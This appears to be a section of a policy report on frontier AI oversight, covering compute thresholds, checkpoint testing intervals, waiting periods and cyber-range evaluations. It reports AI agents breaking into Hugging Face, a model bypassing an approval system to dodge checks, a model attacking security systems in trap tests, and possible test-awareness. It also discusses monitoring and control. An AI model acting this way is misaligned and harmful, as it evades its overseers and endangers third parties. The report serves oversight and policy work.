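*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of using compute this way. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, and more capable models can generally do more harm. Compute is also easy to measure, hard to reduce without making the model worse, and possible for outsiders to verify. Because compute tracks cost, a high threshold spares small companies and universities. But Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They would then use capability evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs.

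Sara Hooker, who then led a research laboratory at the AI company Cohere, argued against the thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker's main objection is that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. For example, Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from the year before with more than 20 times as many weights. The 6 × weights × tokens rule gives about 7 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama 3 8B and about 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon 180B, so the better model used roughly a fifth of the compute. Pretraining compute also doesn't account for gains made after pretraining, such as those from fine-tuning and longer reasoning. Hooker suggests adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

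The two papers agree that compute alone can't show how dangerous a model is, but they differ on how much harm a wrong threshold does. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer writes a notice and perhaps runs some unnecessary tests. If a dangerous model stays below it, the evaluations that Heim and Koessler rely on may never become compulsory, because those duties start only when a model crosses the threshold. This is a good reason to set the threshold low and make the first duty easy to meet.

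A fixed number also weakens with time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP at one date would take

10²⁶ / 2^(36/8) ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

three years later, which is below even the EU's line. A regulator could instead set the threshold in effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms. It would then need to know how efficient each developer's methods were, and developers keep those secret.

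Defenders of compute thresholds usually reply that the first model to reach a dangerous capability will still be very large. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the biggest spenders benefit from better algorithms too, so they will probably discover new capabilities before anyone else can reproduce them cheaply. If so, a threshold near the top of the range of training compute covers the first model with each dangerous capability, which gives regulators time to prepare for cheaper models with the same capability.

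### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

A disclosure on 4 December 2026 weakened that reply. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some with considerably less, and that some of the models below that level had advanced the frontier of capabilities. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his conclusion that compute is a poorer guide to the pace of frontier progress than outsiders expected, because many recent gains came from better algorithms.

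*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, credited McCandlish's figure to the article in which Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on the same day. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov traced it to McCandlish's own post and pointed out that McCandlish had written "most", which leaves room for exceptions. Nesov guesses that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, used more than 10²⁶. According to backslashN, McCandlish also confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. That matters in California, where the legal definition counts it too.

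A Claude model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model under SB 53, so the law does not require Anthropic to publish a report when it releases one. If Nesov is right about the larger models, Anthropic is still a frontier developer and still needs a framework. A rival with equally efficient methods could keep all its models below the threshold and have no duties under the law, even if one of them were among the most capable in the world.

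McCandlish cited the Hugging Face incident as an example, saying that reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold had left it outside the rules. In that incident, which METR investigated in August 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described the 10²⁶ threshold as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more strong models between the two thresholds. He also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up AI research, as well as the size of a single training run.

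A bill that Anthropic drafted for the US Congress uses the lower threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP. David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser in the Trump administration, opposes it. In October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quoted his prediction that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". By the end of November he was arguing that its costs would burden smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he estimated the training compute of the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

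McCandlish's figure, published four days later, undercuts that comparison, because several models at or near the frontier were at most a tenth of the size Sacks supposed. The gap already existed in early 2025, when Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick, in an exchange Willison quotes, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

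Sacks's argument is stronger when applied to the future. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each chip, the hypothetical training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $14 million. Most start-ups can't afford that today, but the price of computing keeps falling, so a fixed compute threshold will cover more of them each year. A revenue condition like California's would protect them, but it would also exempt a small company that trains a dangerous model.

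The hypothetical training run falls between the two compute thresholds, so it would need a notice in the EU but would be outside SB 53. Yet with reasoning, tools and better prompts, the finished model was forecast to complete between 25 and 84 per cent of the practice break-ins.

Efficient training is also a problem for international agreements. Some proposals would have governments monitor every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model, and backslashN fears that smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough, or already are. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. These figures are guesses about undisclosed company information, but they suggest that monitoring would still be useful, with less margin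 for error.

### Proposals for earlier duties

California may be the first to go further. Governor Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) in September 2026, after what it calls apparent attempts to use AI to create bioweapons, and cases of AI agents defeating security protocols. He asked a group of experts how to update the state's laws, and their recommendations came out on 18 November. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, which would have to undergo independent testing and verification at every stage, including training. The state could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. The legislature has not yet enacted the recommendations.

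Amodei has called for progressively more regulation at the federal level. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (June 2026) reported that he wanted Trump's executive order strengthened to require testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for automated AI research. His November essay, which also announced Anthropic's delay of pretraining, outlines legislation based on five principles. Amodei would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. He would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and regulate the overall pace of frontier AI development.

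The duty to assess risks would affect a planned training run the most. A company would have to complete a risk assessment every time it *commences training* of a new frontier model, covering alignment, monitoring and security. OpenAI's safety cases are similar, but they are voluntary and start only at reinforcement learning. Government agencies or licensed third parties would also test models. The government could block a release, internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk, using a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

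This would be a veto rather than a licence, because a developer could begin training unless the government objected. An official deciding whether to object before pretraining would have to rely on the developer's forecasts of dangerous capabilities, and developers have published almost no record of how accurate such forecasts are. An objection to poor weight security would be easier to justify, because an inspector can check that in advance.

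The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of advanced AI, supports much of this list but thinks it falls well short. Lifland supports the assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He expects disputed judgements about blocking to be unavoidable because risk assessment is so immature, but he would still rather the government made them than the companies. His larger objection is that safety would take years of slower development, and the group thinks the American lead over China is much shorter than that. It therefore wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

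Amodei's speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland calls the idea promising and estimates its effect with the group's forecasting model. If the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges. Anthropic's 14-day trial period, if it lasted, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. By the same model, postponing one pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

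That last estimate is a reason to regulate something other than the single training run. Lifland prefers caps on the compute a company uses for AI research, which *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out. Each company would log all its computing work in chip-hours, along with who ran it, on which model and for what purpose, and publish the totals. In the paper's example, a cap reduces capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's compute, and serving customers then takes 51 per cent.

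A company couldn't escape such a cap by training smaller models, since the experiments that make training more efficient would also count towards it. Cheating would be the harder problem. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think further auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. Auditors would also need a rule to separate research on capabilities from other research, which is difficult when the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

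## Testing checkpoints during training

Once a training run is under way, the developer can test a saved copy of the model instead of relying on forecasts alone. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues for testing well before release, because staff can misuse an unreleased model, the model may behave in ways nobody intended, and a thief can steal the stored weights.

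### From saved weights to a decision

Training programs regularly save checkpoints so that a hardware fault doesn't destroy weeks of work. But a checkpoint from pretraining is hard to test directly, because it continues text instead of following instructions. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a benchmark may not be informative before fine-tuning. The team therefore copies the weights, briefly fine-tunes the copy to answer questions and use tools, and gives it the programs an attacker would have. The original can keep training in the meantime.

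The team starts with quick, automated tests. In what the Forum calls a relative capability assessment, it compares the checkpoint's benchmark scores with those of an older model the company has already judged safe enough to release. If the checkpoint scores consistently lower, the run can continue. For a dangerous ability, the team also needs an alert level, a score below the capability threshold. If a checkpoint reaches that level, the team examines it more closely.

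More detailed assessments take longer. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model has one skill that experts think attackers lack, such as the laboratory technique needed to make a biological weapon. A threat simulation has people work through a long stretch of an attack, some with the model and some without, to measure how much the model helps. Developers sometimes run these tests in parallel.

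The developer then continues the run, adds safeguards before continuing, or stops. It could also go back to an earlier checkpoint, change the data slightly and retrain until the model scores below the thresholds. SaferAI warned against this in comments on the first version of OpenAI's safety framework. Changes made late in training tend to be shallow, and repeated attempts favour models that happen to score low on the tests. The developer may also end up with a model just below every threshold, which could be more dangerous than one that exceeds a single threshold.

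### How often companies have promised to test

Early safety frameworks tied tests to increases in effective compute. OpenAI aimed to test at every twofold increase and Anthropic at every fourfold increase. SaferAI welcomed OpenAI's shorter interval as a substantial improvement. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase.

A multiple means little without a starting point. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic counted from the last model it had tested comprehensively. The policy also called for a new assessment once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not specify a starting point, so the natural reading is that they counted from the previous test.

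Companies have largely dropped these fixed multiples. OpenAI left its twofold rule out of the framework it published in April 2025, and in later versions of its own framework, Google DeepMind commits only to testing its most powerful models regularly. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now publishes periodic risk reports. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice choose their own test points. In December 2025, METR found that nine of twelve company policies covered the timing of tests and eight included conditions for halting development.

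One of those eight was Anthropic's. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the February revision rolled back a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. Anthropic's reason was that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards. A company can therefore keep testing checkpoints without promising to stop if a result is bad.

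### A run of 100 days

Suppose a run lasts 100 days at constant speed, and the developer tests the finished model on the last day. The run has used a quarter of its compute by day 25 and a sixteenth by day 6, so tests at every fourfold increase leave the last 75 days uncovered. In general,

last gap = length of the run × (1 − 1 / multiple).

If the whole run uses 10²⁶ FLOP, the toy forecast of loss and scores puts the model at the lower threshold, 20 per cent on the practice break-ins, on day 44, after 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

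| Test at every | Tests fall on about day | Last gap | Wait from crossing the threshold to the next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold increase | 1.6, 3, 6, 12.5, 25, 50, 100 | 50 days | 6 days |
| Fourfold increase | 1.6, 6, 25, 100 | 75 days | 56 days |
| Sixfold increase | 0.5, 3, 17, 100 | 83 days | 56 days |

Under the fourfold rule, the model scores 7 per cent on day 25 and 57 per cent at the next test. The doubling rule does much better here, but partly by luck, because if the model had crossed the threshold on day 51, the developer would not have found out for 49 days.

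Testing at fixed multiples of compute makes it easier to compare models, because each doubling shrinks the reducible loss by the same proportion. It works poorly near the end of a long run, when the model is most capable and a doubling takes weeks. To keep the last gap between tests to ten days, the developer would have to test at every 1.11-fold increase in compute. It would be simpler to test at fixed multiples early in the run and at a fixed interval of days later.

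Counting from an older model can leave even longer gaps. If the last fully tested model used a third of the new run's compute, a fourfold rule requires no test during the new run. Counting effective compute partly corrects this. If the new training methods are twice as efficient, the run ends at six times the old model's effective compute. It reaches four times on day 67, so a test is due then, but that is still more than three weeks after the new model crossed the threshold.

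### Setting the alert level

A developer can work backwards from the threshold to decide how low the alert level has to be:

alert level = threshold − r × (g + d + s)

- r is the expected rise in the score, in points per day, over the period in brackets.
- g is the number of days between quick tests.
- d is the number of days the deeper tests take.
- s is the number of days needed to put safeguards in place afterwards.

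The deeper tests usually take the most time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's Code of Practice, under which at least 20 business days (about 28 calendar days) is appropriate for most systemic risks and test methods. METR also had about four weeks of access to GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, and spent three of them on active testing.

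Suppose the developer of the 100-day run tests quickly once a week, needs 28 days for the deeper tests and has its safeguards ready. It needs 35 days of warning, so the alert has to sound by day 9. The score rises by an average of 0.55 points a day over the next 35 days, which puts the alert level at

20 − 0.55 × 35 ≈ 0.8 per cent.

A single success on a set of 100 break-in tasks could easily be chance. The developer could use a larger or easier set of tasks, for example by scoring each step of a break-in separately.

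The developer could also pause the run during the deeper tests. The margin then has to cover only the seven days between quick tests, and the alert level rises to about 15 per cent, which is much easier to measure. But a run of this size needs about 29,000 chips. At $2 an hour for each chip, leaving them idle for 28 days would cost about $39 million, unless the developer can use them for something else. Without the pause, the developer has to accept more false alarms.

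The method's weak point is r, because the developer has to estimate future progress. In the toy run, the score rises by only about 0.11 points a day between day 2 and day 9. A developer that expected this rate to continue would set the alert level at 16 per cent. The model reaches that score on day 38, leaving less than a week before it crosses the threshold, instead of 35 days. Errors in the loss forecast matter too. If loss turned out 0.010 nats lower than forecast, the model would cross the threshold on day 27 instead of day 44.

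### Abilities that form between tests

The margin also depends on abilities growing gradually enough for quick tests to detect them. SaferAI cites research by Catherine Olsson and colleagues in which in-context learning, the ability to learn from material in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. SaferAI argues that some other change could therefore alter a model's risk over a threefold increase or less, which would make a fourfold interval between tests unsafe. In the 100-day run, an ability that formed between day 30 and day 90 would develop entirely between two tests on the fourfold schedule. The twofold schedule would include one test in that period, on day 50.

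This is a good argument against the fourfold interval, but weaker evidence about how quickly dangerous abilities form. In-context learning appears early in training, when the model can do little harm and a fivefold increase may take only a few days. Hacking into a well-protected network takes many skills, which may not all develop at the same time. The dispute over emergent abilities has not settled how often such a combination appears suddenly.

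Signs inside the model could give earlier warning of a new ability. In Howe's small transformers, an attention head formed before the models could copy a repeated pattern, and the gap was about 15 per cent of the training run. In a 100-day run, that would be 15 days, which is enough for two weekly tests but only about half the time the deeper tests need.

Testing an unfinished checkpoint also understates the final model's capabilities. Developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, so a checkpoint from the middle of a run scores worse than a complete model trained with the same compute. The team can correct for this by training a copy of the checkpoint briefly with a falling learning rate before testing it.

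The gains from reinforcement learning, tools and better prompts are harder to allow for, because a quick fine-tune reveals only some of them. If these gains eventually equal those from using five times the compute, the checkpoint from day 9 could already be developed into a model that crosses the 20 per cent threshold, even though it scores below 1 per cent that day.

A developer that kept the checkpoints from its previous model can use them to estimate how much capability a quick fine-tune misses. If one of those checkpoints scored 5 per cent after the quick fine-tune and 25 per cent after full post-training, the team should treat a score of 5 per cent on the new run as a sign that the new model could reach 25 per cent. This estimate will be too low if the new post-training is better than the old.

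### Astra's warning in August 2026

OpenAI's Astra shows how an alert can work while a model is still in development. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 7 August 2026) reports a large advance in tests over "the past few days". The night before publication, these results and expert assessments had led OpenAI to conclude that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in cybersecurity. It had placed earlier models no higher than High, the level below.

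Before confirming Astra's Critical rating, OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, 25 days after the announcement.

A quick benchmark was not enough to assess Astra. The model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that the training data might have contained the answers. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser, where it broke out of the sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

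August's pauses should not all be treated as responses to these results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models and gives two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra, and the early evidence about Astra. On 1 September the company linked the two-week pause to the incident alone. If the two weeks had ended by 18 August, as the wording suggests, the pause must have begun before the conclusion about Astra. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer and restarted on 28 August.

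That restart came three weeks after the alert, which gives some idea of how large s can be. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical, so ideally they would have been in place before Astra reached that level. But on 18 August the company was still moving work into more secure environments, and a significant number of tasks were waiting. The pause limited the risk in the meantime but couldn't undo any exposure from the days or weeks before the tests.

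OpenAI has since added automated monitors that can flag problems before the next test. They cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. If a monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covers. The monitors look for dangerous actions, so they may miss an ability that the model has not yet used.

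OpenAI had given a general warning before this result. According to Particle News, a news aggregator, the scores of OpenAI's models on capture-the-flag exercises rose from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent in November, and the company said that coming models might reach High. It released the first model it treated as High in February 2026, so the warning was sound, but it named no particular model, and High is lower than Critical. The exercises could not have supported a much longer forecast either, since at that pace scores would have reached 100 per cent within about six weeks.

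In its August announcement, OpenAI cited tests and expert judgement but no earlier prediction for Astra. The company may have made one internally, but without seeing it, outsiders can't tell whether the test results matched what OpenAI expected.

### Waiting before a model is put to work

A test can't prevent as much harm if staff are already using the model. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it will wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build its successors. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that this is well below the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the industry, and that he may lengthen Anthropic's wait.

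Fourteen days is enough for several rounds of quick tests but only half the time that the EU's Code considers appropriate for most deeper tests. The main purpose of the wait, however, is to slow the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. Using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker.

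Others would change or supplement the wait. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider limits on research compute about as good as the wait, or slightly better, and would ideally use both. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) would require 90 days of public use before a model could help build its successor. Public use would reveal problems that a company's own testers had missed, but it would also subject the public to those problems.

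In the other November proposal, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, Anna Wang (2026) suggests that a developer send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint it wants to use. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights, so the auditor can later confirm which model the company is using without holding a copy. For a set number of days after that, staff could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since some problems, such as those involving long tasks or large groups of agents, take longer to find.

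Training would continue during the wait. Wang decided against pausing it because developers would then have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints. Better training methods would also accumulate during a pause and could then be applied all at once. In the 100-day run, a checkpoint submitted on day 44, with a score of 20 per cent, would be available to staff on day 54. The model still in training would by then score about 28 per cent, but nobody could use it for ordinary work until it had completed its own wait.

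The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. The developer would judge this first, and would face a penalty if its judgement later proved wrong. The developer would therefore have to test checkpoints often enough to know when the rule applied, and an auditor would need some way to tell an honest underestimate from a self-serving one.

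## What assessment of the trained model adds

Once post-training is over, testers no longer have to guess how much reinforcement learning, tools and better prompts will add to a checkpoint's score. They can give the finished model whatever an attacker would give it and let it work for days.

### A well-protected network

Full elicitation means removing whatever might hide an ability. Testers switch off the safeguards that make the model refuse and connect it to tools through scaffolding, the software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. They give it plenty of time and tokens, and they repeat each task because a model that fails at first may succeed on a later attempt.

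The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, went a long way towards this in tests it reported on 1 December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) so far. OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra is its successor.

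The Zero Energy range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak path for models to find in its earlier ranges, but it planted none in this one. The models received one goal, to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, and no further help.

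| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate is very probably above 78 per cent. A model with that rate would succeed in all 12 only about one time in 20. The run times also show why a generous time budget is part of elicitation. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, it would have recorded at least half of GPT-6 Astra's runs as failures.

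*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.

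Other conditions may have made the models look weaker than they are. AISI notes that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a skilled attacker. The test is strong evidence that both models can get through a small, well-protected network on their own when nobody is defending it. How they would do against an active security team is still unknown.

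### What the earlier model's results would have predicted

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so a forecaster would have had no trend to extrapolate and would naturally have predicted that the next model would fail too. AISI's expectations were similar. When the results came out, its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

Scores on shorter tasks would have been a slightly better guide. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by a security company, compared the two models on small, separate challenges:

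| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion (avoiding detection) | 51% | 52% |

A forecaster with only Sol's scores would have known that the next model could gain at most 6 points on the first skill and 15 on the second. Even small gains compound over a long task, as they do on a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer. In a 30-step break-in with no retries, a model that gets each step right 85 per cent of the time succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time. Its success rate rises to 16 per cent if it gets each step right 94 per cent of the time, and to 74 per cent at 99 per cent.

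Real models can retry, and real steps differ in difficulty, so these figures only illustrate how much two models with similar scores on short tasks can differ on a long one. The evasion scores hardly changed between the two models, which is a reason to doubt that success on an undefended network would carry over to one with a good security team.

The newer methods for forecasting abilities that weak models lack would also have been hard to use. One gives a model part of a worked solution, but AISI had not planted a route on which to base one. Testers therefore also had no fixed list of steps for giving Sol partial credit.

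Tests of GPT-6 Astra itself gave much better warning. OpenAI had said in August that it could not rule out Critical capability, and anyone who believed the September rating would have expected the model to do well on Zero Energy. Extrapolating from GPT-6 Astra's result would also have predicted GPT-6.2 Astra's well, except that the median cost fell by about 60 per cent, whereas extrapolating from Sol to Astra would not have worked.

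### Behaviour that nobody had a test for

Testers of a finished model can also notice things they weren't looking for. On the Zero Energy range, the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in any of its earlier ranges, and a test that only recorded whether a model used a known technique correctly would not have revealed it.

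Some behaviour appears only when a model works for hours on a real job. OpenAI describes a model that bypassed an automated approval system through a series of steps that each looked acceptable on their own. The model told its user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to avoid the system's checks. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI stopped staff from using the model, turned the incidents into new tests, and began to monitor whole sequences of actions as well as single ones. A reviewer could have predicted from the training plan that a model built for long tasks would be persistent, but it would have been much harder to predict which gap it would find in the approval system.

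### What it costs to wait

By the time a developer learns anything from a finished model, it has already paid for the training. At $2 an hour for each chip, the hypothetical 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $139 million. The developer can't recover that money, so in principle it should not affect the decision about what to do next. But the finished model could start earning revenue at once, and each further week of testing delays that revenue. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can reject its recommendations, although a board committee oversees their decisions.

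The weights also exist by then, and staff may be using the model. METR argued in January 2025 that testing a model just before release doesn't address misbehavior during training or internal use. An agent might sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. METR compared AI development with research on dangerous pathogens and with nuclear technology, where society demands strong security long before deployment. It also objected to companies developing models in secret, because this exposes the public to risks it doesn't know about.

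In early 2025 much of this was a prediction. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. eWeek reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their models accessed real organisations during evaluations. Full elicitation adds to this danger because testers give a very capable model tools and switch off its safeguards. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI paused runs in its research clusters in which its frontier models could execute code. The company says meeting its new security standards has brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

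OpenAI's rules of 18 November require one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, models train without internet access during research, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation that GPT-6 Astra must pass before staff can use it. OpenAI then monitors all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

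For the dangers METR described, the review before staff use matters more than the one before release, but there is less evidence for it because nobody has yet used the model for ordinary work. Outsiders have only begun to examine this stage. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents a pilot assessment, covering one month, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It examined the misalignment risks from AI agents that the companies used internally.

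### How far to trust the results

Two assessments of GPT-6 Astra gave different results for the ability that OpenAI's Critical threshold describes. Irregular found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In expert-led assessments at OpenAI, the same model broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The testers may have chosen different targets, or OpenAI's experts may have elicited more of the model's ability. Unlike a successful attack, a failed one doesn't settle whether a model has an ability, because the testers may not have tried hard enough. A developer that had seen only Irregular's result might well have rated the model High and applied weaker safeguards.

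A test result also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's earlier ranges in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the version AISI had tested before. With so few attempts, a gap at least this large in the later version's favour would appear about one time in eight even if the two versions were equally good. But the later checkpoint also completed a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done, so a real improvement is more likely. A developer that keeps training after its tests may therefore release a stronger model than the one it assessed.

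Testers often have little time. AISI had the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model within about a week. Under the EU's Code of Practice, 20 business days is appropriate for most such tests. A model as slow as GPT-6 Astra could complete only two typical runs back to back in four days, so testers with little time have to run many copies in parallel. AISI published its report about two weeks after the launch, too late for customers to consider it before they started using the model.

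Outside testers may have more time but face other restrictions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week arrangement, starting in December 2026, in which the nonprofit laboratory will examine OpenAI's alignment tests. Its staff can read the raw reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. However, OpenAI decides whether they get any further access and can ask for non-public information to be cut from the report. They can't publish results about internal models, so the public will learn least about the models that pose the risks METR described. Transluce will say publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

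A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. Astra may have learned to stay within its limits, or it may have been better at spotting the trap, and we can't tell which from these results alone. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses models' awareness of tests among the weaknesses of fixed tests. The company also monitors models during training and when staff use them, simulates deployment, and has auditors try to provoke bad behaviour, but it acknowledges that each of these methods has limitations.

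Even an overall verdict on a company's models applies only to a certain date. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers three threats, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February, but noted that the evidence could still plausibly support the lower rating.

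The report covered the period up to 15 July, before the release of Claude Opus 5. At that date, Anthropic's most capable model was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5 and was used only internally. The same verdict may not hold for later, stronger models.

### Whether "shift left" pays

In software, most defects seem to cost about the same to fix whenever a team finds them before release, while a few design flaws cost much more. Even when a late fix is expensive, though, it usually removes the flaw. Once the team has changed its three services and its app, the thief's 30-day token no longer works. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a finished model has less satisfactory choices:

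| Response | Main cost | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards | Delay, monitoring, interference with legitimate work | The ability, behind safeguards that sometimes fail |
| Restrict release | Lost sales | The ability, for approved users and anyone who steals the weights |
| Retrain | Another run, about $139 million and 100 days in the example | Perhaps the same ability, if it comes from general skill |
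| Abandon the model | Everything the model could have earned | The weights, until the developer deletes every copy |

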